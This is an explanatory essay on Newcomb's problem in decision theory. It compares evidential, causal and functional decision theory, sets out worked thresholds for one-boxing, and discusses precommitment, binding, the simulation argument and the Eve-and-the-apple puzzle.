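# Precommitment or present belief: what rational choice requires in Newcomb's problem

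## What is the dispute about?

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the part of philosophy that studies how a rational agent, human or otherwise, should choose under uncertainty. A predictor examines the agent, forecasts its choice, and sets the prizes according to that forecast before the agent chooses. Two ways of reasoning that agree about nearly every ordinary decision lead to opposite choices here. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus.

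In the standard version, the agent faces two boxes. An open box visibly holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The predictor put the million in the closed box if it foresaw one-boxing, and left that box empty if it foresaw two-boxing. By the time the agent chooses, the contents will not change. The agent knows all this, and also knows that the predictor is almost always right. The agent cares only about getting as much money as it can.

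| | Closed box holds $1,000,000 | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist in California, devised the puzzle around 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice" (1969), the article that made it famous. The *Journal of Philosophy* called the resulting interest "Newcombmania".

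Most of the literature on Newcomb's problem asks which choice is correct, but it also raises a narrower question. If taking one box is at least sometimes rational, must the agent have committed itself to that choice before the prediction, or is it enough to act on what it believes now, however strange that belief sounds?

### Two ways to calculate

An agent's credence in a claim is how strongly the agent believes it, expressed as a probability. The utility of an outcome is a number for how much the agent values it, and in Newcomb's problem dollars can stand in for utility. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the act will lead to that outcome. For example, if someone has a credence of 0.2 that a raffle ticket will win $100, the ticket has an expected value of $20.

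The trouble starts with the phrase "lead to". In Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that in both cases she would have had more fun not studying, and that she should therefore not study. This is an argument from dominance, in which one option is better than the other in every possible state of the world. It fails because studying makes passing more likely. Suppose passing is worth 5 to her if she doesn't study and 1 if she does, while failing is worth −2 if she doesn't study and −8 if she does. If her credence in passing is 0.9 given that she studies and 0.2 given that she doesn't, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has −0.6. So she should study, and the credences used in the calculation have to vary with the act.

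Everyone accepts this. But studying is related to passing in two ways. It is evidence that the student will pass, and it helps her pass. She doesn't need to know which relation justifies having different credences in passing depending on whether she studies. In Newcomb's problem only the first relation holds, because the agent's choice is excellent evidence about what is in the closed box but has no effect on it.

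Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news about the outcome. It weights each state by the agent's credence in that state on the supposition that it performs the act:

V(act) = Cr(full | act) × u(act, full) + Cr(empty | act) × u(act, empty)

Here Cr stands for credence, u for utility, and "full" and "empty" for the two possible states of the closed box. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, the figures are:

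V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

One-boxing has a much higher expected payoff, and it would still have the higher one with a far worse predictor. For an accuracy of R, the comparison is between R × $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000 for two-boxing. The first is larger whenever R exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. Some people would still find two-boxing intuitive at that accuracy. Neal quotes Nozick's guess that at an accuracy of 0.6 all of us would take both boxes, but thinks the guess is mistaken.

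Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act expected to cause the best results. Since nothing the agent does now can alter the closed box, the credence that it is full stays the same for both acts. Call that credence p:

U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing has an expected payoff exactly $1,000 higher than one-boxing for any value of p, and the calculation doesn't use the predictor's accuracy. An agent nearly sure that the box is empty, with p at 0.01, expects $10,000 from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing. If the agent is nearly sure that it is full, with p at 0.99, the figures are $990,000 and $991,000.

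Both calculations use the agent's own credences. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, objects that decision theorists call these quantities subjective but never formally separate them from the objective facts. Sjölander therefore adds the agent's model of the world to each definition as a separate variable. Under these definitions, an agent can follow EDT or CDT exactly while being badly wrong about its situation.

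A third view is functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out in *Functional Decision Theory*. On this view, the agent should choose as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or modelled. That includes the predictor's model, so the agent should take one box.

### Precommitment, binding, disposition, policy

People in this debate use "committing to one box" to mean several things, and the example of saving for retirement helps distinguish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes someone who sincerely plans to save but, each time the moment comes, prefers one more small indulgence first, so the plan has no effect on what they do.

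A precommitment is a step taken beforehand that fixes or constrains a later choice. For example, a saver might set up a standing order that moves money every payday to an account their debit card can't reach. Cancelling it would take a phone call and some embarrassment, which may be enough to deter them. In Newcomb's problem, "beforehand" means before the prediction, because a later step can't influence what the predictor does.

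Binding is the strongest precommitment, and it leaves the later self nothing to decide. The saver pays into a fund that releases no money before the age of sixty-five, so on payday there is no choice to make about that money. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes agents who bind themselves as turning their future selves into automatons that execute a plan. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two abilities that the word covers. One is having an extra option, an act available now that leads straight to where the plan would have led. The other is having the willpower to carry out whatever one has planned. The retirement fund and the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast are examples of the first. *Ulysses' will* (2012) classes such external constraints as real self-control, but not as willpower.

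A disposition is a standing tendency to choose in a certain way, whether or not the agent adopted it on purpose. Some people, for example, save money because they grew up in thrifty households, without ever having resolved to save. A predictor that studies people before they choose may well be detecting traits like this one. An agent disposed to take only the opaque box can therefore find a million dollars in it without ever having resolved to choose that way.

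A policy is a rule that specifies what to do for each thing the agent might observe. For example, a savings policy might be to save a tenth of the salary in a normal month, half of any bonus, and nothing in a month when the car breaks down. In the standard Newcomb's problem, the agent observes nothing that distinguishes a full box from an empty one, so a policy is just a single act. If the agent can look inside the box before choosing, a policy has to specify both what to do if it is full and what to do if it is empty.

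### The two answers

Almost everyone agrees that an agent that learns of the problem before the prediction and can bind itself to taking one box should do so, because binding itself at that point causes the predictor to put the million in. Schwarz calls this uncontroversial. Yudkowsky, in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, notes that even causal decision theorists accept it, though he argues for a much stronger conclusion.

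The first camp holds that present reasoning alone never leads a rational agent to take one box. Once the predictor has left, the closed box is either full or empty, and the open one contains $1,000. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* asks the reader to imagine a friend who knows what is in the closed box and has promised to signal the better choice. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is full or empty, so the agent can follow this advice without waiting for it. If a rational agent leaves with only the closed box, that must be because of something an earlier self arranged. Schwarz accordingly says that a rational agent might end up one-boxing but cannot rationally decide to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a milder version, in which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, although the resulting act is irrational and still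 freely chosen. The two versions differ on whether the agent decides anything at the end.

The second camp holds that one-boxing is rational without any earlier commitment. The agent relies on its present beliefs, including that the forecast very probably matches whatever it is about to do, so taking only the closed box almost certainly means getting $1 million. Carlsmith, in *Can you control the past?*, feels the pull of the imaginary friend but rejects the conclusion. The complaint is that under CDT, the agent compares sums it should not expect. With p at 0.01, the agent values one-boxing at $10,000, although it is nearly certain that anyone who one-boxes gets $1 million. For Carlsmith, the clearest case involves two exact software copies of one agent, who must choose alike. He says the argument for cooperating with one's copy "could be made equally well before the copying or after". If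 that is right, it does not matter when any promise was made. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise present one-boxing as something an agent can do "without need for precommitments", and writers in this camp often add that one-boxers end up richer.

The camps do not correspond neatly to EDT and CDT. When Schwarz taught the problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers reasoned as evidential decision theorists. Many argued that being committed to taking one box makes the million likely to be there, which uses the first camp's premise to support the second camp's conclusion. Much of the dispute is about whether the premise supports that conclusion when nobody committed to anything in advance.

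### Two beliefs that sound crazy

Critics of one-boxing often say that it requires believing something absurd. There are two candidates, and they need separate treatment.

One belief at issue is that such a predictor exists. Neal quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, calling the set-up science fiction that "never has faced and never will face any real person". When *Scientific American* ran the puzzle in the 1970s, some readers wrote that the situation was physically impossible. One of them, a physicist, argued that the predictor would have to gather information faster than light to know everything that would reach the agent's eyes. Gardner printed Nozick's review of those letters in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Neal thinks a predictor of modest accuracy is possible. A well-funded and unscrupulous experimenter could sort people by education, birthplace and so on,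 find out how often each sort takes one box, and predict from that. This would never come near 99.99% accuracy, which Neal thinks only a simulation of the agent's thoughts could achieve, but EDT and CDT already give different answers at much lower accuracy. However unlikely the predictor may be, its existence is an ordinary factual question, and evidence can count for or against it.

The other candidate is the belief that a present choice bears on what is already settled. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* has an exasperated causal decision theorist object that one-boxers must think their choice can affect the box even though the predictor has already left. Carlsmith accepts this strange idea and calls our "control" over such things "a wild and disorienting fact". No further track record would resolve this disagreement, because two people can agree about every observable detail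 of the predictor's record and still disagree about whether the belief is true.

Nozick's example, reprinted in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, shows where the absurdity is supposed to lie. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease and would have passed on the gene for it, which also produces a leaning towards scholarship. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to one in professional baseball, but he reasons that choosing graduate school would be a sign that he has the gene, so he chooses baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree. The man is right that his choice is *evidence* about his father, but it is wild to let that evidence guide the choice, because playing baseball cannot change who his father is.

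Two-boxers think that one-boxing repeats the mistake from the disease case. One-boxers need a relevant difference between the cases, and Yudkowsky and Soares propose that a predictor models the agent's reasoning, while a disease does not. Nozick, who sided with the two-boxers, was careful about how much the parallel could prove. The disease case is easier, and it does not settle Newcomb's problem until someone explains why Newcomb's problem is harder, because whatever makes it harder might also change the answer.

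Someone can believe in a near-perfect predictor without believing that one-boxing is rational, and vice versa. A two-boxer can be convinced that the predictor is real and almost infallible, and Nozick stresses that such a person expects to go home with $1,000. An evidential decision theorist can think the predictor is only 55% accurate and still take one box. So an argument that near-perfect predictors are impossible doesn't settle the dispute about rational choice, and an argument that no one can control the past doesn't show whether the predictor exists.

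### What the answer depends on

Which answer fits a given case depends mostly on whether the agent knew about the problem before the prediction was made, what it can see when it chooses, and whether its belief about the predictor is well founded.

An agent can precommit only if they know about the problem before the prediction is made. In the usual version, the agent learns about the boxes only afterwards. Neal considers it essential to the puzzle that the agent then has ample time to think, because earlier deliberation might causally influence the prediction, in which case even CDT could favour deciding to take one box. Several of the readers whose letters Nozick reviewed said they would try hard to settle on one box if the prediction was still to come, but would take both if it had been made before they had considered the problem. Some of these readers hoped to change their minds at the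 last minute and take the extra thousand as well, but Nozick remarked that they gave the predictor too little credit.

EDT's case for taking one box depends on the agent not knowing what the closed box holds. If that box is transparent, the agent's credence that it is full is 1 or 0 whichever act it considers. EDT then favours taking both boxes, as CDT does, while Yudkowsky and Soares would still take one. An agent can also work out what the box holds without looking. In a story Neal discusses, the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, and she knows that her fellow students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can infer that her closed box is empty.

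The stories differ a good deal in how much they support the belief that the predictor is right. Leslie (1991) imagines having faced the boxes twenty thousand times, often choosing as randomly as possible at the last moment, and finding that the predictor was right every time, which is stronger evidence than most people have for anything. Neal observes that a 90% success rate with other people is weaker support than it looks, because an agent with some unusual trait may suspect that they are among the 10% the predictor gets wrong. That suspicion is harder to hold when the rate is 99.99%.

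Whether a belief is well founded is also separate from whether it is true. To get the experiment started, Neal's unscrupulous experimenter might bribe people to pose as past participants and vouch for a track record that does not exist yet. Their listeners would have decent grounds for a false belief. Someone else might believe in a real predictor because of a dream, which would be a true belief with poor grounds. If each has a credence of 0.99 that the forecast matches their choice, EDT assigns one-boxing a value of $990,000 in both cases, because its formula does not account for where a credence came from.

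## When do present beliefs alone favour taking one box?

An agent that is too late to precommit can still have reason to take one box, depending on what it believes. EDT favours one box if the agent believes the predictor is at least slightly better than chance, while FDT's recommendation depends on how the agent believes the predictor works. Even CDT favours one box if the agent sees a small chance that its choice affects the closed box, or that it is the predictor's simulation and not the real player. The sizes of the two prizes determine how confident the agent must be in each case, and the usual prizes require surprisingly little confidence.

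### Accuracy slightly better than chance

EDT's threshold of 50.05% holds for the standard prizes. If the closed box can hold M and the open one holds K, EDT favours one-boxing when the accuracy R exceeds 1/2 + K / 2M. Neal notes that an accuracy above 55% would be enough even if the closed box could hold only ten times as much as the open one.

R has to be the agent's own credence given everything it knows, including what it knows about its own mind. If the predictor works only by detecting people's first inclinations, an agent that notices its first inclination was to take both boxes can infer that the closed box is probably empty. Changing its mind later would give it no new evidence about the box, so EDT favours taking both. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the felt "tickle" of an inclination, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention that it yields a version of EDT that two-boxes.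 Neal blocks it by stipulating that nothing the agent knows, including its first inclination, should alter its credence that the prediction matches its choice. That assumption is natural if the predictor foresees changes of mind, but doubtful for a cruder predictor.

Arif Ahmed argues in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* that it is irrational to think the predictor's infallibility makes a difference, and that the thought reflects a well-documented cognitive illusion. Many people feel that infallibility changes everything. If the predictor cannot be wrong, nobody ever takes one box and finds it empty, or takes both and finds the million, so the two-boxer's comparison seems to lose its point. The arithmetic of EDT supports Ahmed's first claim. At accuracy R, one-boxing leads two-boxing by $2,000,000 × R − $1,001,000, so every percentage point of accuracy adds $20,000. Going from 99% to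 100% raises the lead from $979,000 to $999,000, and going from 55% to 56% raises it from $99,000 to $119,000. Under CDT, accuracy makes no difference to the choice. Someone who takes both boxes at 99% and one box at 100% therefore needs some other theory to justify the switch.

### One procedure, two places

For FDT to favour taking one box, the predictor must be accurate, and its accuracy must have the right explanation. Replacing the predictor with a copy of the agent shows why. In a case from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the contents of the closed box. A causal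 decision theorist defects, because her choice has no effect on her twin's and defecting earns her $1,000 more either way. Her twin reasons identically, so both leave with $1,000.

The twins in Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* are deterministic software copies with the same inputs, so they must make the same choice. Leslie had imagined something similar, a universe in which a person has an exact double in the other half. To get a bird killed in the other half, the person need only throw a stone in the right place in their own half. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing", which is not true causation but works just as well for getting the bird killed.

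Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between such twins subjunctive dependence, and they explain it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both compute 6288 + 1048 and display 7336. Neither display causes the other, and they match because both calculators compute the same function. Similarly, the agent's choice is the output of a decision procedure that selects an act based on the agent's beliefs and goals. To forecast that choice, the predictor models the agent, whether mentally, on paper or in a computer simulation, and works out what the procedure selects. So the procedure runs first in the predictor's model and later in the agent.

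When the agent asks what would happen if its procedure selected one box, it has to suppose that the predictor's model of that procedure also selected one box, and therefore that the closed box is full. If the model is fallible, this connection is weaker but still exists, just as a calculator that occasionally malfunctions is still a good guide to what another calculator displays for the same problem.

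The idea goes back to FDT's forerunner, Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory*, which extended the causal diagrams used in some versions of CDT to represent the decision-maker as a computation correlated with other computations elsewhere. In both theories, the rational choice depends on the procedure the agent runs now and whether the predictor ran something like it earlier.

So the agent has to believe that the predictor modelled its reasoning. A predictor that merely checks whether the agent had a two-boxing professor might be just as accurate, but the agent's procedure plays no part in that check, and FDT then favours taking both boxes. In practice the agent may be unsure which kind of predictor it faces. Let q be its credence that the predictor models its procedure, and R the accuracy of such a model. If the predictor does model it, one-boxing is better by (2R − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000.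 Otherwise one-boxing costs $1,000. One-boxing comes out ahead overall when

q × (2R − 1) > 0.001.

If an agent is certain that a model of it exists, its present beliefs favour taking one box when the model is more than 50.05% accurate, the same threshold as under EDT. If the model would be 99% accurate, a credence of about 1 in 980 that it exists is enough.

### Supposing the impossible

The phrase "if the procedure selected one box" raises a well-known difficulty for FDT. The procedure is a mathematical function, so what it selects from given inputs is a mathematical fact. If it selects both boxes, supposing that it selects one is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 7337 rather than 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and they have no general account of how to work out what would follow from such a supposition. Schwarz set out the problem in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018).

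In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something impossible, such as that there is a largest prime, and derive an absurdity. Whatever follows from the supposition counts as true under it, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If we treated the supposition that FDT recommends two-boxing the same way, the closed box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and, Schwarz adds, a round square. An agent that supposes FDT recommends two-boxing while remaining certain of elementary arithmetic is also certain of facts that rule the supposition out, so its credences violate the laws of probability.

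Schwarz also asks whether the agent may hold the procedure's answers in other problems fixed when supposing that it had answered this one differently. If not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because a different act has advantages in a different problem.

A more recent essay, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), applies the objection to the ordinary Newcomb's problem. A realistic predictor runs a procedure similar but not identical to the agent's. The agent must then ask whether the predictor's procedure would also have given a different answer in the impossible world where the agent's procedure did, and the essay identifies nothing that could settle this. It also quotes an example from the philosopher William MacAskill about a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign where ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. The physical device doesn't determine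 whether the two calculators run the same algorithm. They do if the sign means the opposite in that country, but not if it means what it means here.

Schwarz suggests a milder supposition, that one is the kind of agent who takes one box, which is possible because such agents could exist. But if the agent evaluates this supposition by asking what it would expect on learning that it was true, the amended theory can favour an act merely because it would be good news, which FDT's defenders wanted to avoid. Suppose that a gene inclines people to take both boxes and that the predictor tests only for the gene. Learning that one is a one-boxer would be good news about one's genes, so the amended theory favours taking one box, much as the man in Nozick's disease case favoured baseball.

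Defenders also reply that while the agent is deliberating, it doesn't yet know which answer is impossible, so it can assume that its procedure selects one box and deduce what it can about the predictor's model. People already reason this way about numbers. Some tests for large primes depend on how likely the results would be if the number were not prime, even when it is. There are also theories of probability for reasoners who are unsure of some logical consequences of what they know, which weakens Schwarz's point about incoherent credences. Some defenders add that CDT is no better off, because it relies on claims about what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise, and philosophers disagree about what makes such claims true. This reply seems to me the weakest, since the alternatives in CDT could at least have happened.

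The other replies show that an agent can sensibly reason about an output it doesn't know, but they don't supply a rule for procedures that are merely similar. FDT doesn't need such a rule for Carlsmith's twins, who share one procedure and one set of inputs, but it does need one for a predictor working from notes on scratch paper. FDT's case for one-boxing is therefore strongest when the predictor's model of the agent is closest to a copy.

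The 2026 essay also questions whether the mechanism should matter at all. Its example is a genetic test and a simulation that always return the same verdict. FDT seems to favour taking both boxes if the predictor used the test and one box if it used the simulation, although anyone who knows one verdict knows the other. A defender of FDT can answer that if the simulation's verdict always follows the gene, whatever the person's reasoning, then it does not depend on that reasoning, and FDT would favour taking both boxes in either case. I think that answer works, but it also requires the agent to know what the simulation's verdict depends on.

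### A doubt about causes

CDT favours both boxes because the agent is sure that its choice has no effect on the closed one. Ninan, a philosopher at Tufts University, questioned whether people can be that sure in "Illusions of Influence in Newcomb's Problem", an unpublished manuscript from 2006. Perhaps there is a trapdoor under the table, or perhaps causes can work backwards. Let c be the agent's credence that its choice does control the box, so that taking one box fills it and taking both leaves it empty. In that case one-boxing is better by $999,000, and otherwise it is worse by $1,000:

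U(one box) − U(both boxes) = c × $999,000 − (1 − c) × $1,000 = c × $1,000,000 − $1,000

One-boxing wins as soon as c exceeds 0.1%. The agent is still following CDT to the letter.

Ninan, a two-boxer, thinks people are drawn to one-boxing by mistake. When they imagine standing before the boxes, they cannot fully believe the official story, and their remaining doubt makes one-boxing attractive. In his view, someone who did fully believe it should take both boxes.

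An agent can easily acquire a doubt of that size. Suppose it starts with a credence of one in a million that its choice controls the box, and otherwise expects an ordinary predictor that is right 99% of the time. It then sees 1,000 correct predictions in a row. An ordinary predictor had only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of such a streak, so the agent's credence that its choice controls the box rises to about 2.3%, over twenty times the level needed to favour one-boxing.

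Neal defines a proper Newcomb's problem as one in which the participants have strong enough evidence about the set-up to ignore the possibility that they are wrong. This is reasonable in a thought experiment designed to test theories on a fixed case, but it means that CDT's usual answer applies to people in a state of mind that few would have after a thousand correct predictions in a row.

Huw Price and Yang Liu's *“Click!” Bait for Causalists* (2018) raises a different difficulty for causal decision theorists. If declining the $1,000 causes the predictor to have filled the box, CDT and EDT both recommend one-boxing. Price and Liu argue that decision theory itself gives us reason to see causation as partly subjective, as many philosophers already see chance. On this view, an agent might properly judge that its choice causes the box to be full, without being mistaken about trapdoors or physics.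 Causal decision theorists who reject this view need an independent account of causation and a reason why causation, so understood, should guide choice when the evidence favours the other option.

### Might the agent be the simulation?

CDT can favour taking one box even without backward causation or a change to the payoff table. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who considers himself a one-boxer, gives the only justification for one-boxing that makes sense to him. A person could base the choice on anything, such as whether the name of an obscure childhood friend has an odd number of letters. To predict even such choices reliably, the predictor must have a simulation so detailed that it amounts to another copy of the person. The person deliberating might then be that copy, whose choice affects the contents of the closed box by ordinary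 causation.

Neal had already made this argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), where he also uses it to answer the objection based on an imaginary friend who can see into the closed box. If the agent is a simulation, the friend may not be there, and a friend who is there and understands the situation will advise taking only the closed box.

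Let s be the agent's credence that it is the simulation. If it is, one-boxing gets the real player $1,000,000 more than two-boxing. If it isn't, one-boxing costs $1,000. Then

U(one box) − U(both boxes) = s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000

which is positive when s exceeds 1/1001. This is slightly lower than Ninan's threshold because a simulation that takes one box gives up nothing, since the real player decides separately about the open box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work out the case where the agent considers both possibilities equally likely. One-boxing is then ahead by $499,500.

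The argument works without a near-perfect predictor. Cooper and colleagues describe one that tosses a coin. On tails, it simulates the agent and uses the result to decide whether to fill the box. On heads, it decides at random, so it is right 75% of the time overall. Philosophers disagree about how an agent should divide its credence between worlds that contain different numbers of its copies. Depending on the rule, the agent's credence that it is the simulation is either 1/4 or 1/3, and both are far above the 1/1001 needed to favour taking one box.

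Thirding, the rule that gives 1/3, weights each world by the number of copies of the agent in it. If the coin is biased so that the predictor simulates the agent with probability t, the predictor's accuracy is 1/2 + t/2, and thirding gives the agent a credence of t/(1 + t) that it is the simulation. CDT with this belief favours one box once the credence passes 1/1001, which happens when t passes 1/1000 and the accuracy passes 50.05%. EDT starts to favour one box at exactly the same accuracy.

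Cooper and colleagues prove that the agreement extends to many other problems, where CDT with suitable beliefs about being a copy can endorse the policy that looked best in advance. But their methods require the prediction to vary smoothly with the agent's probability of taking one box, so they don't cover Nozick's original predictor, which left the box empty if the agent randomised at all. Even where the methods apply, they show only which beliefs would make CDT favour one box, not whether the agent should have those beliefs.

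The argument assumes that the agent can't tell whether it is real. The 2026 essay replies that an agent who knows it is conscious can tell, since we may stipulate that the simulation isn't. Neal accepts that someone who regards the simulation as a "zombie", with no inner life, should treat it like any other statistical method and take both boxes. But a faithful simulation of a person who reasons "I am conscious, so I am real, so I will take both" will go through the same steps, and the predictor will leave the box empty. If the simulation lacks that thought, it differs from the person in the reasoning that leads to the choice, and it will predict badly. To get below the threshold, an agent that would otherwise split its credence evenly between being real and being simulated must also be at least 99.8% sure that no conscious simulation exists, and few arguments about consciousness justify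 that much confidence.

A better objection is that the predictor may not simulate anyone. Neal's experimenter, for example, sorts people by education and birthplace instead. Quantum physics rules out perfect copies of brains, and nobody knows whether coarser copies would predict choices well. Neal suspects that a conscious near-copy is possible in principle but would sometimes choose differently from the original. Programs on digital computers are much easier to copy, so Carlsmith's twins are less far-fetched than a simulated human. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything sure to act as it does, even without a literal simulation. That is hard to accept when the prediction comes from a table of statistics, because anyone deliberating about the boxes can rule out being a row in that table.

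The other assumption is that the simulation cares about the real player's money, even though it will probably cease to exist soon after choosing and will never spend any. The 2026 essay points out that decision theory generally assumes self-interest, and a self-interested simulation has no reason to care what the real player gets. Neal agrees that such an agent should choose as if it were real, so that CDT favours both boxes. But he doubts that this kind of self-interest is coherent, because people change from minute to minute, and someone who cares nothing for a near-duplicate might have no grounds for caring about their own future self. I don't find this convincing, because people can care about their future selves as continuations of their own lives, and the real player does not continue the simulation's life.

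Still, the simulation doesn't have to care very much about the real player's money. Suppose it values a dollar for the real player at a fraction w of a dollar for itself. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real player, one-boxing wins if w is above 0.001. If the simulation is completely indifferent to the real player's money, the argument fails and precommitment matters again. Before the examination, a wholly selfish agent would want any simulation of it to take one box, but the simulation, once running, would have no reason to do so.

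Neal uses the simulation argument against EDT. If near-perfect accuracy requires simulation, then CDT also favours taking one box in the cases where one-boxing seems most obvious, so those cases are not evidence that EDT is the better theory.

### Small credences and large prizes

Several of these thresholds are close to one in a thousand because the open box holds a thousandth of the closed box's prize. They rise quickly as that prize shrinks. In the table, the open box always holds $1,000, and the FDT row assumes that a predictor modelling the agent would be 99% accurate.

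| One-boxing wins if the agent's figure exceeds | Prize of $1,000,000 | Prize of $10,000 | Prize of $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT: accuracy of the predictor | 50.05% | 55% | 75% |
| FDT: credence that the predictor models its procedure | 0.102% | 10.2% | 51% |
| CDT: credence that its choice controls the box | 0.1% | 10% | 50% |
| CDT: credence that it is the simulation, if it cares fully | 0.0999% | 9.1% | 33.3% |

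Uncertainty about decision theory itself can also favour taking one box. An agent unsure whether EDT or CDT is right might weight the value each theory gives an option by its credence in that theory. With a 99% accurate predictor and the standard prizes, EDT values one-boxing at $979,000 more than two-boxing, and CDT values it at $1,000 less. A credence in EDT of just over 1 in 980 is then enough to favour one-boxing. MacAskill and colleagues defend this kind of hedging in "The Evidentialist's Wager", arguing that an altruist should often follow EDT even while thinking CDT considerably more likely to be right, because EDT also counts what the choice indicates about many similar decision-makers.

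The forum post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* considered whether hedging explains why one-boxing is popular on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality. In the site's 2012 survey, 61.4% of respondents chose one box and 6.6% chose both. When readers of the post were polled on their confidence, a majority reported at least 99% confidence in one-boxing. That looks more like conviction than hedging, although someone who was hedging might give the same answer after allowing for their uncertainty.

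We have good reason to be suspicious of an argument that requires so little belief. With a prize of a billion dollars, a credence of one in a million that the choice controls the box would be enough to favour taking one box, and hardly anyone's opinions about trapdoors and backward causation are that precise. Hedging between theories also assumes that a dollar of advantage according to EDT can be weighed against a dollar according to CDT, which is disputable.

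Each strange hypothesis also has an opposite. For example, the experimenter might empty the box if someone takes it alone and fill it if someone takes both. If the agent's credence in that is d, one-boxing is the better choice only when c − d exceeds 0.1%. So the agent needs more than a general openness to strange hypotheses. They need a reason to think one is more likely than its opposite, such as a long record of correct predictions.

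Lowering the prize helps to separate the motives for taking one box. The 2026 essay puts only $2,000 at stake in the closed box. CDT then favours one box only if the credence that the choice controls the box exceeds 50%, so a small doubt is no longer enough. EDT with a 99% accurate predictor still favours one box by $960. People who take one box for a million but both boxes for $2,000 may have been acting on a small doubt.

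## What does committing before the prediction achieve?

Even CDT favours binding oneself to one box before the prediction, and how much the binding is worth depends on how reliably the predictor responds to it. Let p₁ be the agent's credence that the closed box will be full if it binds itself, and p₀ its credence that the box will be full if it doesn't. An unbound agent that follows CDT will take both boxes, so

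U(bind) = p₁ × $1,000,000

U(stay free) = p₀ × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Binding is better whenever p₁ exceeds p₀ by more than 0.001. With a 99% accurate predictor, the credences p₁ and p₀ are 0.99 and 0.01, and binding is worth $979,000. With an infallible predictor it is worth $999,000, and the agent should be willing to pay nearly that much to bind itself.

It should also make sure it can't untie them later. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an online guide that favours FDT and its relatives, describes a CDT agent that pays an assistant $100 to threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the open box behind. After the predictor has gone, the agent unexpectedly gets the chance to send the assistant away for another $100. By CDT it should pay, because it can then take the $1,000 in the open box. It should pay even if it believes that the predictor foresaw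 this and left the closed box empty. If the predictor did, the agent goes home with $800, which is $200 less than if it had never hired anyone.

### Eve and the apple

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) explains the value of binding with a puzzle that involves no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, speeding up so that he finishes within an hour. Eve will be expelled from Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces, but not if she takes finitely many. Taking any one piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so she is better off taking it, whatever she does about the others. By this reasoning, she takes every piece. In Meacham's version, the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to Eve, and expulsion is worth −10. She ends up at −9, although refusing every piece would have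 left her at 0.

According to Arntzenius and colleagues, each of Eve's choices was rational, provided she was sure that it would not influence her later ones. A plan to stop after a million pieces doesn't help her, because she has the same reason to take the next piece as she had to take the others. Meacham adds that willpower would not help an agent that follows CDT throughout. A plan that agrees with CDT leads to the same choices the agent would have made without it, and carrying out a plan that conflicts with CDT means no longer following CDT.

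Eve needs an option at the start that removes the later choices. If she can irrevocably commit herself to taking the first million pieces and no more, CDT permits this, and she stays in the Garden with nearly the whole apple. Arntzenius and colleagues write that agents without this option suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". They say that rational people should welcome the ability to bind themselves, but that lacking it is no deficiency in rationality. Schwarz reads them as making the stronger claim that an ideally rational agent needs this ability.

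A CDT agent that merely resolves to take one box is in Eve's position. When the boxes arrive, it has a reason to take the extra thousand, and a competent predictor will have foreseen that it would do so. If the agent has bound itself, it gets the million, but on this account it made its rational choice when it bound itself, and taking one box later isn't a choice.

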